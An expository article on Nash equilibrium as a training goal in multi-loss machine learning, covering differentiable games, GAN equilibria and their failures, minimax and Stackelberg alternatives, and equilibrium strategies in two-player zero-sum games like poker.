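# Nash equilibrium as a training goal in machine learning, and why learning often fails to reach it

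## Several losses at once: players, gradients and Nash equilibrium

Multi-loss optimization trains machine-learning systems in which each of several components minimises its own loss, a number that measures how badly it does its task. Training lowers the loss by changing the component's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them in a neural network. Each loss also depends on the other components' parameters, so there is usually no setting that minimises every loss at once. Designers therefore aim for something weaker, a Nash equilibrium, which is a setting of all the parameters at which no component can lower its own loss by changing only its own parameters. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of interdependent choices, as does the practice of calling a component a "player" and its parameters its "strategy". A player may be just one network inside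 a larger program.

Such systems are common. *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020) lists half a dozen kinds. The best known is the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. A curiosity module pairs an agent with a prediction network. The network learns to predict the situations the agent reaches, and the agent earns reward for reaching situations the network fails to predict. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, so each agent's reward depends on what the others have learned. The list also includes less obvious cases, such as synthetic gradients, where one network learns to predict the training signal of another.

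### Why one loss is easier

The gradient of a loss f at the parameters θ, written ∇f(θ), is the vector that points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent steps the other way: it replaces θ by θ − α∇f(θ), over and over, where the learning rate α sets the size of the step. Whether this arrives anywhere depends on how quickly the gradient itself changes. Suppose that moving θ by a distance r never changes the gradient by more than Kr. A Taylor expansion then gives

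f(θ − α∇f(θ)) ≤ f(θ) − α(1 − αK/2) ‖∇f(θ)‖²

For any α between 0 and 2/K, the amount subtracted on the right is positive unless the gradient is zero. For example, if f(x) = x², then K is 2 and each step multiplies x by 1 − 2α, which moves x closer to 0 exactly when α is between 0 and 1.

So the loss f falls at every step. If f is also "coercive", meaning that it grows without limit as the parameters do, then the parameters stay within the bounded region where f is no higher than it was at the start. Because f has a lowest value in that region, its decreases must shrink towards zero, and so must the gradients. The parameters could still drift forever among several critical points, where the gradient is zero, but not if those points are isolated or if f is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Letcher proves that under these conditions gradient descent converges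 to a critical point from any starting point.

These conditions are mild. Almost all smooth functions have isolated critical points, and coercivity typically fails for a loss like eˣ, where descent moves left forever without reaching a minimum. The theorem guarantees convergence to a critical point, though not necessarily the best one. However, *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) cites results showing that gradient descent almost always avoids saddles, which are critical points from which the loss decreases in some direction.

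The argument requires a measure of progress, a single number that falls at every step and stops falling only at a critical point. A single loss can serve as that measure, but with two losses no measure is automatically available. Player 1's step is meant to lower player 1's loss assuming player 2 stands still, but player 2 moves at the same time. Letcher and colleagues point out that in adversarial networks neither network's loss is a useful guide to image quality, and that for some games no measure of progress can exist.

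### Differentiable games and their Jacobian

The framework in general use comes from Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*. A differentiable game has n players. Player i controls a parameter vector θᵢ and has a twice continuously differentiable loss Lᵢ(θ₁, …, θₙ), which may depend on everyone's parameters. The definition does not require any loss to be convex, because the players it has in view are neural networks. Stacking each player's gradient with respect to its own parameters gives the simultaneous gradient:

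ξ(θ) = (∇₁L₁, ∇₂L₂, …, ∇ₙLₙ)

In simultaneous gradient descent, every player takes a gradient step on its own loss at the same time, so θ becomes θ − αξ(θ). A critical point of the game is a point where ξ(θ) = 0. The update has the same form as ordinary gradient descent, with ξ in place of ∇f, but ξ need not be the gradient of any function, so there may be no single function that the players are jointly descending.

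The game Jacobian H, the matrix of derivatives of ξ, shows whether there is one. For two players it has four blocks:

- top row: ∇₁₁L₁ and ∇₁₂L₁
- bottom row: ∇₂₁L₂ and ∇₂₂L₂

The diagonal blocks contain each player's own curvature, which is how its gradient changes as its own parameters change. The off-diagonal blocks describe how each player's gradient changes as the other player's parameters change. For a single loss, H is the ordinary Hessian, which is symmetric because the order of differentiation makes no difference. In a game, the two off-diagonal blocks come from different losses, so H need not be symmetric. Like any square matrix, it can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a symmetric part S = ½(H + Hᵀ) and an antisymmetric part A = ½(H − Hᵀ).

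Near a critical point the two parts do different work. Let δ be a small displacement from the point, and let the steps be very short, so that δ changes at the rate −Hδ. Then

d/dt ½‖δ‖² = −δᵀHδ = −δᵀSδ

since δᵀAδ is zero for any antisymmetric matrix. As Mahesh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put it in *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games*, S determines how fast the distance to the point changes at that instant, while A only rotates the state around it.

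Two small games show the extremes. In both, player 1 controls the number x and player 2 controls the number y. If both players have the loss xy, then ξ = (y, x), the Jacobian is symmetric, and A = 0. Simultaneous descent is then descent on a single function, and Balduzzi and colleagues use the established term "potential game" for this case. If player 2 has the loss −xy instead, then ξ = (y, −x) and S = 0. This leaves only rotation, which causes the troublesome circling in adversarial training. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game with S = 0 everywhere "Hamiltonian", after the equations of classical mechanics.

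The second of these games is also zero-sum, meaning one player's loss is the other's gain. In every two-player zero-sum game, the interaction between the players appears only in A, and S contains only the curvature of each player's loss in that player's own parameters. This is why *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) can describe S as the part of the dynamics in which the players optimise independently. That description does not hold in general-sum games, where interests may be partly shared. For example, when both players have the loss xy, the interaction is entirely in S.

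### Nash equilibrium, global and local

Write θ₋ᵢ for the parameters of every player except i. A point θ* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every strategy θᵢ open to that player,

Lᵢ(θ*ᵢ, θ*₋ᵢ) ≤ Lᵢ(θᵢ, θ*₋ᵢ)

The inequality covers changes by one player at a time, with the others held fixed. Two players might still both do better by changing together.

Checking this inequality for a neural network would mean searching the network's whole parameter space, which is infeasible. A local Nash equilibrium requires the inequality to hold only for θᵢ close to θ*ᵢ. *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Ratliff, Burden and Sastry, 2014) gives tests that use only derivatives at the point being checked. At a local Nash equilibrium of a game without boundaries, every player's own gradient is zero and every diagonal block ∇ᵢᵢLᵢ has no negative eigenvalues,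 so no player's loss curves downward along its own parameters. Zero gradients and strictly positive eigenvalues in every diagonal block are enough for a strict local Nash equilibrium, where any small move by one player alone increases that player's loss. The tests do not use the off-diagonal blocks, which also affect whether gradient steps settle at the point, so being a local Nash equilibrium and attracting gradient descent are separate properties.

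A point where every player's gradient is zero need not be a Nash equilibrium. In an example from Letcher and colleagues, player 1 chooses x to minimise x² + y², and player 2 chooses y to minimise −(x² + y²). The simultaneous gradient is (2x, −2y), which is zero at the origin. Player 1 cannot lower its loss there by changing x, but y = 0 is the worst choice for player 2. Its loss is 0, and moving y to 0.1 would lower it to −0.01. The origin fails the second-order test because the second derivative of player 2's loss with respect to y is −2. The game has no equilibrium, since player 2 can always lower its loss by moving y further from zero.

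If y is restricted to the interval from −1 to 1, equilibria appear at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Player 2's gradient is not zero at either point, but the boundary prevents player 2 from moving further. So when strategies are bounded, a point can be an equilibrium without being a critical point, and the reverse is also possible.

A game can also have infinitely many equilibria. In an example from Ratliff and colleagues, two people heating adjoining rooms choose u₁ and u₂, with losses u₁²/2 − u₁u₂ and u₂²/2 − u₁u₂. Each person's best reply is to copy the other, so every point on the line u₁ = u₂ is a strict equilibrium. Both losses on that line equal −u₁²/2, so equilibria farther from the origin are better for both people, but neither person can reduce their loss by moving alone. Changing the coefficient of u₁u₂ in one loss from −1 to any other number leaves the origin as the only equilibrium. *Local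 Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria in 'Almost All' Zero-Sum Continuous Games* (2020) proves a more general result for two-player zero-sum games, that in almost all of them every local Nash equilibrium is strict and isolated.

### Why players mix, and when an equilibrium exists

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails in secret. The player called Even wins a penny from Odd if the coins match, and Odd wins a penny from Even if they differ. None of the four possible outcomes is an equilibrium, because whoever has just lost would have won by switching. An equilibrium appears only when the players may randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions; a pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. If Even shows heads with probability p and Odd with probability q, Even's expected gain is

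(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

At p = q = ½ this is zero, and it stays zero if only one player changes their probability. At any other pair of probabilities, at least one player can gain by changing their own.

Games whose only equilibria are mixed are common. *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics* reviews results for games with randomly drawn payoffs. In two-player zero-sum games, the chance that a pure equilibrium exists goes to zero as the number of actions grows. Without the zero-sum restriction, it tends to 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent.

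Nash showed in 1951 that a mixed equilibrium gives probability only to actions that are best replies to the other players. All the actions in the mix therefore do equally well, and a player loses nothing by shifting probability among them. Expected loss is linear in a player's own probabilities, so the diagonal blocks of the Jacobian are zero, as *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) notes, and nothing in a player's own loss pulls it towards the equilibrium mix. Matching pennies is one of the exceptional games that "almost all" leaves out, since writing x for 2p − 1 and y for 2q − 1 turns it into the rotating game with losses −xy and xy.

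Two theorems say when an equilibrium must exist. John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928 for mixed strategies in two-player zero-sum games. Daskalakis, in *Equilibrium Computation and Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives the broader form now in use. Let player 1 choose x from a set X to minimise f(x, y), and let player 2 choose y from a set Y to maximise it. If X and Y are convex and compact (closed and bounded), and f is continuous, convex in x and concave in y, then

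minₓ maxᵧ f(x, y) = maxᵧ minₓ f(x, y)

The left side is the case where player 1 commits first and player 2 replies, and the right side reverses the order. Equality means that neither player is at a disadvantage from going first. The common number is the value of the game, and a pair of strategies that attains it is a Nash equilibrium.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, dropped the zero-sum condition and proved that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many actions, has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. The proof, about a page long, maps each combination of strategies to the set of combinations that are best replies to it. This set is convex because expected payoff is linear in a player's own probabilities, so any blend of two best replies is also a best reply. The graph of the map is closed because payoffs are continuous. A fixed-point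 theorem of Shizuo Kakutani then guarantees that some combination belongs to its own set of best replies. Nash called such a combination "self-countering", and it is an equilibrium.

Convexity in each player's own strategy keeps the set of best replies in one piece. For example, let f(x, y) = (x − y)², with both numbers between 0 and 1. Player 1 chooses x to be close to y, and player 2 chooses y to be far from x. The function is convex in x, as the theorem requires, but it is also convex in y, where it should be concave. Player 2's best reply is 1 when x is below ½ and 0 when x is above it. At exactly ½, both 0 and 1 are best replies, but no number between them is. The best reply therefore jumps past ½, the only point where the two players could have met. The value of f is ¼ if player 1 commits first and 0 if player 2 does, so there is no pure equilibrium. There is a mixed equilibrium, in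 which player 2 chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, player 1 stays at ½, and neither can do better by changing strategy. Irving Glicksberg later proved that games with continuous losses on compact strategy sets always have a mixed equilibrium.

The theorems that guarantee a pure-strategy equilibrium don't cover neural networks, because each network's loss is not convex in its own parameters and the parameters usually have no bounds. Letcher and colleagues warn that Nash equilibria may not exist in the games they study, and Daskalakis says the same of non-convex games in general. Glicksberg's theorem is of little practical help because it requires bounded parameters, and the equilibrium it guarantees is a probability distribution over whole networks, whereas ordinary training produces a single network.

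### Approximate equilibria and exploitability

Training stops after finitely many steps, so in practice the aim is an approximate equilibrium. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can lower its loss by more than ε while the other players stay fixed. Daskalakis combines this with the local version, requiring only that no player can lower its loss by more than ε with a move of length at most δ.

Exploitability turns the same idea into a measurement. For each player, take the current loss and subtract the lowest loss the player could reach while the others stay as they are. Then add up the differences:

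exploitability(θ) = Σᵢ [ Lᵢ(θ) − min over θ′ᵢ of Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) ]

Exploitability is the sum of the most each player could gain by switching strategy alone. No term can be negative, so the sum is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. If it is ε, no player can gain more than ε by switching, so the strategies form an ε-equilibrium. Some authors divide the sum by the number of players, which matters when comparing published figures. In matching pennies, suppose that Even plays half and half while Odd shows heads 60 per cent of the time. Each player's expected winnings are still zero, but Even could switch to heads every time and win 0.2 pennies a round on average. Odd can gain nothing against an even mix, so the exploitability is 0.2. In the game (x − y)², no pair of pure strategies has an exploitability below ¼.

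Exploitability is the standard measure in games small enough to calculate it exactly. For large networks, the minimum in the formula is hard to compute because finding a player's best reply is itself a training problem. If the search stops before it finds the best reply, the measured exploitability is too low.

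## How a generative adversarial network makes the wanted result an equilibrium

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce new examples, usually images, that resemble a collection of real ones. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues built it from two networks in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). The generator G turns a vector z of random numbers into an image G(z). Because z is random, G defines a probability distribution over images, written p_g. The discriminator D takes an image x and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that x is real rather than generated. The designer wants p_g to equal p_data, the distribution that the real images come from, and sets up a game in which that outcome is an equilibrium.

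Both networks share one value function:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real images and the second is over generated ones. Training changes the discriminator's parameters to increase V, which pushes its output towards 1 on real images and towards 0 on generated ones. It changes the generator's parameters to decrease V, so the game is zero-sum. Training alternates between k gradient steps for the discriminator and one for the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, which requires the least computation. The generator receives no real images. Its gradient is calculated through the discriminator, from how each pixel would have to change to raise the discriminator's output.

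### Why matching the data is an equilibrium

The proof starts by holding the generator fixed. Each possible image x contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. If D may be any function at all, its value at one image places no limit on its value at another, so each contribution has its own maximum. An expression of the form a log d + b log(1 − d) is highest at d = a/(a + b), which gives the best discriminator:

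D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Putting D* back into V leaves a quantity that depends on the generator alone:

max over D of V(D, G) = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p_data, p_g)

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is the mean of two quantities, the average of log(p_data/m) under p_data and the average of log(p_g/m) under p_g, where m is the average of the two distributions. It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise, rising to log 2 when they do not overlap. The lowest value the generator can reach against a best-replying discriminator is therefore −log 4, which it reaches only when p_g = p_data. The best discriminator then outputs ½ everywhere.

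A generator that matches the data and a discriminator that always outputs ½ form a Nash equilibrium. No discriminator can do better against that generator. The generator cannot gain by changing its output, because V equals −log 4 whatever it produces when the discriminator always outputs ½. As in matching pennies, this means the generator's own loss does not keep it at the equilibrium. Other distributions are not equilibria because each would let the discriminator gain.

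An example with two possible outcomes, A and B, shows the numbers (using natural logarithms):

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Generator | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best discriminator | 0.583 | 0.375 |

The value is 0.7 log 0.583 + 0.3 log 0.375 + 0.5 log 0.417 + 0.5 log 0.625, or about −1.344. At equilibrium it would be −log 4, about −1.386. The gap of 0.042 is twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two rows of probabilities.

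If the discriminator stays frozen at 0.583 on A and 0.375 on B, the generator's best reply is to produce A every time, since A has the higher score, rather than to match the data. This lowers the value to about −1.547. When the discriminator then replies, its output falls to 0.412 on A and rises to 1 on B, and the value climbs to about −1.152, which is worse for the generator than the starting value. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this problem, in which a generator trained too long against an unchanging discriminator maps many different inputs to the same output. It is usually called mode collapse, where a mode is a peak of the data distribution.

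### A loss that nobody has to write

Without a discriminator, the designer would need a formula for how far the generated images are from real ones. Comparing pixels does not work, because a good new image need not match any particular old one. The designer also cannot compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence directly, because the real distribution is available only as samples and the generator produces images without giving their probabilities. The discriminator can be trained on samples alone, and since D*/(1 − D*) equals p_data/p_g, it estimates the ratio of the two distributions without a formula for either. Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*, count not having to design a distance measure by hand as a core appeal of the method. The learned loss also changes during training. When the generator corrects one visible flaw, the discriminator's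 training shifts to the differences that remain.

With the original value function, the generator learns very little early in training, when its images are poor and the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. Suppose the discriminator gives an image a 0.01 probability of being real. If it computes that output by passing a score through the logistic function, as is usual, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the score is only 0.01 in size. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested having the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead, for which the slope is 0.99. This "non-saturating" loss keeps the same equilibrium, but the game is no longer zero-sum, because one player's gain is no longer exactly the other's loss.

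### Limited discriminators and finite data

The proof and the accompanying convergence result both cover all distributions and all discriminators. Under the convergence result, p_g reaches p_data if the discriminator attains its best reply at every step and p_g itself moves in small enough steps. This works because V is convex in p_g. But training changes the generator's parameters, and V is not convex in those. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that using a network introduces multiple critical points, and they rely on the good performance of such networks in practice.

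Finite data cause a separate difficulty, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence between a continuous distribution and any finite sample from it is log 2, the maximum, however large the sample. Training on a finite set of images therefore cannot measure the divergence used in the proof. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with the "neural net distance", the largest difference that any discriminator of a given size can detect. With enough training images, the value of this distance on the sample is close to its value on the full distribution.

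The drawback is that the distance can be near zero for very different distributions. Arora and colleagues prove that a discriminator with p parameters cannot distinguish the real distribution, by more than a margin ε, from a fixed set of roughly (p log p)/ε² images drawn from it. A generator could repeat those images forever while the discriminator's output stayed close to ½. More real images would not help the discriminator, because the limit comes from its size. For a network with a million parameters and a margin of 0.1, the set would exceed a hundred million images, ignoring constants. The theorem therefore permits a lack of diversity but does not show that any trained network has one, though Arora and colleagues report that a follow-up study did find the problem in practice. A discriminator that does no better than chance is weaker evidence of a match than the 2014 proof suggests.

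### Games with no equilibrium

The 2014 equilibrium also requires a generator that can match the data. With a finite training set, a perfect match would mean reproducing the training images, which is of little use, and designers commonly restrict the generator in ways that prevent it. In *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) asked whether an equilibrium still exists under such restrictions.

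Their main theorem concerns data from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ greater than 1 in every direction. The generator multiplies standard normal noise by a matrix and adds a shift. The matrix cannot stretch any vector by a factor of more than 1, so the output is always narrower than the data. With the 2014 objective and an unrestricted discriminator, this game has no Nash equilibrium. The same is true of two Wasserstein GANs, though for one of them the proof covers only one-dimensional data. Wasserstein GANs replace the Jensen-Shannon divergence with a measure based on how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

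A one-dimensional example shows why. Let the data have standard deviation 2, and let the generator output wz + u, where w is at most 1 in size. The generator fits the data best when w = 1 and u = 0, which gives a centred distribution that is too narrow. The best discriminator then outputs 1/3 at the centre, where generated points are more common than real ones, and about 0.94 at a distance of 3 on either side. Against this discriminator, the generator can lower its loss by shifting its output to one side, where the scores are higher. The discriminator's best reply is to favour the other side, and the generator then shifts again. No fixed pair of generator and discriminator is stable, so the generator that best fits the data is not part of any equilibrium.

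A mismatch does not always have this effect. Farnia and Ozdaglar show that if σ is below 1 and the generator cannot shrink its noise, the best-fitting generator does belong to an equilibrium in the Wasserstein games. Its output is too wide, so the discriminator gives higher scores near the centre, and shifting the output sideways would lower its average score.

### Mixtures of networks

Mixed strategies can restore the equilibrium. In the example with standard deviation 2, suppose the generator keeps w = 1 but draws its shift u at random from a normal distribution with variance 3. The noise adds variance 1, so the total variance is 4, the same as the data's. Although each individual generator's distribution is too narrow, their mixture matches the data distribution exactly and forms an equilibrium with a discriminator that outputs ½ everywhere.

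Arora and colleagues proved an approximate version of this for neural networks. They assume that for any chosen image, some generator produces almost exactly that image every time. A uniform mixture of about (p log p)/ε² generators, paired with a discriminator that always outputs ½, is then an ε-equilibrium. They also fold the mixture into a single network of roughly p² parameters, where an extra random input selects which part produces the output. This gives an approximate equilibrium in pure strategies. The theorem guarantees little about quality, because a mixture of generators that each produce one memorised image satisfies it.

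Still, small mixtures helped in practice. Arora and colleagues trained five generators and five discriminators together on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They evaluated the generated images with the Inception score, which uses a trained classifier to measure how recognisable and varied images are. Real photographs score 11.24. The mixture scored 7.72, compared with 7.16 for a standard network. A single pair of networks with about as many parameters as the mixture scored 7.34, so extra size explains only part of the gain.

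Oliehoek and colleagues took mixing further by treating the whole game as finite. Computers store parameters with limited precision, so the number of possible networks is enormous but finite. In a finite game with mixed strategies, every local Nash equilibrium is a true one, because a player can gain by moving a little probability onto any better network, however distant its parameters. Since such a network is difficult to find, they define a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, in which neither player can find an improvement with a given amount of computation.

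Oliehoek and colleagues' training method keeps a table of payoffs between all the generators and discriminators found so far. It computes the exact mixed equilibrium of this small game, trains a new generator and a new discriminator against the resulting mixtures, and adds them to the table if they gain anything. They tested it on two-dimensional data with 9 or 16 clusters, avoiding images because image quality is hard to judge objectively. Ordinary GANs missed some clusters, while the mixtures covered all of them, in one case with 1,463 parameters to the ordinary GAN's 7,653. To estimate exploitability, they trained new networks to attack the finished ones. Even small attackers gained against the ordinary GAN, while the mixture's measured exploitability stayed near zero against large ones. These estimates can be too low if the attackers are weak, and the experiments do not show that the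 method works for large image networks.

Even when an equilibrium exists, training may not find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, stresses this point after deriving approximate mixed equilibria. In an example from Arora and colleagues, the data are three evenly spaced points on a circle, and the generator has three movable points, so it could match them exactly. If the generator's points start together and the players take turns making best replies, all three points move together to a different data point each round and never spread out.

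### Letting the generator move first

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that Nash equilibrium is the wrong goal in the first place. It belongs to games where the players choose simultaneously, whereas minimising over G the maximum over D describes a sequence: someone picks a generator, and the discriminator replies to it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. Its solution, a Stackelberg equilibrium or "global minimax point", is a generator x* that minimises

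φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y)

together with a discriminator y* that is a best reply to x*. Such a point exists whenever f is continuous and both sets of strategies are closed and bounded, with no need for convexity. For instance, sin(x + y) has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, not even a local one, because x and y always have the same curvature and one of them is at its worst choice. But the player who moves second can always bring the sum to a peak, so every x is as good as any other for the player who moves first, and each belongs to a Stackelberg equilibrium. In the example with the narrow generator, the best-fitting centred distribution is now the solution. It could gain against a frozen discriminator, but in this game the discriminator always replies.

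Later works have adopted this reading. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) treats the Stackelberg equilibrium as the correct solution concept for its minimax problems, including GANs. *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2025) describes GAN training as a sequential game.

Finding a global minimax point is intractable in general, so Jin and colleagues define a local version. At a local minimax point (x*, y*), y* is a local maximum of f(x*, y), and x* is a local minimum of the worst case over y close to y*, however small that neighbourhood. For example, the origin is a local minimax point of f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y², but not a local Nash equilibrium. With y fixed at 0, player 1 can lower f by moving x in either direction. But if player 2 plays the best reply to x, which is y = 2.5x, the 5xy term outweighs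 the −x² term and f becomes 5.25x², which player 1 minimises by choosing x = 0.

Every local Nash equilibrium is also a local minimax point, so the new goal is easier to meet. If the discriminator's steps are γ times as large as the generator's, the points where gradient training settles become exactly the local minimax points as γ grows without limit, apart from degenerate cases. At any fixed γ, the two sets of points can differ, and many GANs use steps of similar size for both networks. A game may have no local minimax point, and a global minimax point need not be a critical point.

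Farnia and Ozdaglar proposed a compromise that they call a proximal equilibrium. It is a Nash equilibrium of a changed game, in which the discriminator may adjust before the generator's loss is counted, at a cost that grows with the size of the adjustment:

V_λ(G, D) = max over D′ of [ V(G, D′) − (λ/2) ‖D′ − D‖² ]

With λ = 0, adjustment carries no penalty, and the definition gives the global minimax points. As λ grows, the penalty becomes too large for the discriminator to adjust, and the definition approaches the ordinary Nash equilibrium. At values in between, the generator must do well against a discriminator that adjusts only partially. For Wasserstein GANs, Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that the best-fitting generator is part of a proximal equilibrium at a suitable λ, provided the set of best discriminators meets a convexity condition. They measure the adjustment by how much it changes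 the discriminator's gradient with respect to the image, averaged over the real data.

### Where trained networks stop

These definitions matter partly because trained networks can fail to reach Nash equilibria. Farnia and Ozdaglar trained three standard kinds of GAN on two data sets, handwritten digits and celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator steps each. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator alone for up to 10,000 more steps. At a Nash equilibrium, the generator's loss could not have fallen. In all six cases it fell quickly from the start, and the images deteriorated until they were unrecognisable. The trained pairs were therefore not Nash equilibria, although the test cannot show whether those games had one elsewhere.

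When they repeated the test on the proximal objective with λ = 0.1, the loss barely changed and the images kept their quality. Training on the proximal objective from the start also raised the Inception score on CIFAR-10 in four comparisons, by 0.4 to 0.6 points in three and from 2.52 to 4.23 in the fourth. But proximal training used 20 discriminator steps for each generator step, while ordinary training used five, so some of the improvement may come from the extra discriminator steps.

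The most detailed measurements come from Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*. They checked whether critical points are local Nash equilibria, judging by each network's own curvature, and separately whether they are stable. A point is stable, meaning that training returns to it after a small displacement, if every eigenvalue of the game Jacobian has a positive real part. A point can be stable without being an equilibrium, as in their example of a generator with two parameters and a discriminator with one:

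L_G = (θ₂ − φθ₁ − 1)² − ½(θ₁ + φθ₂ − 1)²

L_D = φ(5θ₁ + 4θ₂ − 9)

At θ₁ = θ₂ = 1 and φ = 0, both gradients are zero. With φ frozen, the generator's loss is saddle-shaped and falls as θ₁ moves away from 1. But that movement also changes φ, which turns the saddle until the direction that was downhill points uphill. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian are about 0.18 and 0.41 ± 3.27i, so the players spiral into the point. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball that stays in the middle of a saddle because the saddle spins fast enough.

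Berard and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real networks. They trained GANs with the non-saturating loss and with a Wasserstein loss on a mixture of two normal distributions, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. They then computed the largest eigenvalues at the parameters that had performed best during each run. Gradients there were small, and most of the points appeared stable. The eigenvalues had large imaginary parts, which showed strong rotation around these points. In every case, the generator was at a saddle of its own loss, not at a minimum, and on CIFAR-10 with the non-saturating loss, the discriminator was at a saddle too. The networks still produced good images, so Berard and colleagues questioned whether a good generator needs a Nash equilibrium.

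One clearly negative eigenvalue in a network's own curvature rules out a local Nash equilibrium, so the finding that training did not reach one is well supported, even though only the largest eigenvalues were computed. The evidence of stability is weaker, because stability requires every eigenvalue of the Jacobian to have a positive real part, and a few of the computed ones did not. The saddles could also be local minimax points of the kind Jin and colleagues describe, where the discriminator's response offsets the generator's downward curvature. The measurements can't confirm this, because each network's curvature was measured separately.

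Some evidence does support aiming at local Nash equilibria. *Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) compares ordinary gradient descent-ascent with two methods that use second derivatives to settle only at local Nash equilibria. On a one-dimensional mixture of four normal distributions, the ordinary method found two of the four peaks. Both second-derivative methods found all four, although one of them got worse with further training. So aiming at local Nash equilibria can help with mode collapse on a toy problem, but we can't tell from this result whether it would improve an image network that already works.

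Diffusion models, which build an image gradually over many steps, have since displaced GANs in most image generation. Adversarial training remains important for producing an image in a single step, including when a designer compresses a diffusion model into a faster one. Some recent work on GANs addresses only whether training settles. For example, *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) presents a simplified modern design and judges convergence by the eigenvalues of the Jacobian near the equilibrium.

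Xia, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *UCD*, try to measure how close modern GANs come to equilibrium and conclude that these GANs hardly ever reach it. They tested GANs whose generators produce images of a requested class, such as a breed of dog, and whose discriminators receive the class label along with the image. They gave the discriminator a real image with each possible label in turn and checked whether the correct label scored highest. On ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, the correct label was among the top three only about 10 per cent of the time and among the top ten about 20 per cent. Removing the label from the discriminator's input and also training the discriminator to classify images improved both this measure and image quality.

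The accuracy figure is an indirect sign of equilibrium. The argument for it depends on the generator sometimes producing the wrong class for a label, because otherwise the discriminator isn't trained on mismatched pairs and could output anything for them. At an exact equilibrium, the generator would never make that mistake. A discriminator could also score well on this test while the generator could still improve a lot. Farnia and Ozdaglar's older test is more direct because it changes one network while holding the other fixed and checks whether the first network's loss falls.

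## Why multi-agent systems aim at equilibrium, and when equilibrium is a poor goal

Unlike the designer of a GAN, who controls both networks, the designer of a poker program controls only one player and does not know who the opponents will be, so it makes sense to plan for the worst case. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) illustrates this with two chess moves. The first wins a pawn whatever the opponent does, while the second wins a rook against almost every reply but loses a queen to one. A player who plans for the worst case chooses the first move.

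Game theorists call a strategy "maximin" if its worst result is as good as possible. In two-player zero-sum games, the maximin strategies are exactly the Nash equilibrium strategies, which is why designers of agents for these games aim at equilibrium.

### The guarantee in two-player zero-sum games

Let u(x, y) be player 1's expected winnings when player 1 uses strategy x and player 2 uses y, and let v be the value of the game. At an equilibrium (x*, y*), player 2 cannot gain by leaving y*. Because the game is zero-sum, this means player 2 cannot reduce player 1's winnings either:

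u(x*, y) ≥ u(x*, y*) = v, for every y

Player 1 therefore wins at least v on average against any opponent. If the rules favour one seat, v is negative for the other, but an agent that plays both seats equally often cannot lose on average. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, note that the superhuman programs for checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all came from trying to approximate an equilibrium rather than trying to find and exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

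Rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes shows how the guarantee works. Suppose the loser pays the winner 1 point, or 2 points if either player chose scissors. A player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s wins on average:

- p − 2s against rock
- 2s − r against paper
- 2r − 2p against scissors

The game is symmetric, so its value is 0, and an equilibrium strategy must make all three numbers at least 0. This requires p ≥ 2s ≥ r ≥ p, so r = p = 2s. The equilibrium is therefore 40 per cent rock, 40 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors, the same mix that *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) gives for its variant of the game. This mix breaks even against every opponent. Playing each move a third of the time, as in the ordinary game, would lose a third of a point per round to someone who always chose rock.

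Equilibrium strategies in these games are also interchangeable. Suppose the rules add a fourth move, stone, that scores exactly like rock. Each way of splitting the 40 per cent between rock and stone then gives a different equilibrium strategy. If one player puts it all on rock and the other puts it all on stone, neither can gain by changing. More generally, if (x*, y*) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria, then u(x*, y′) is at least v because x* guarantees player 1 that much, and at most v because y′ prevents player 1 from getting more. The pair (x*, y′) is therefore also an equilibrium, so two designers can choose their equilibrium strategies independently.

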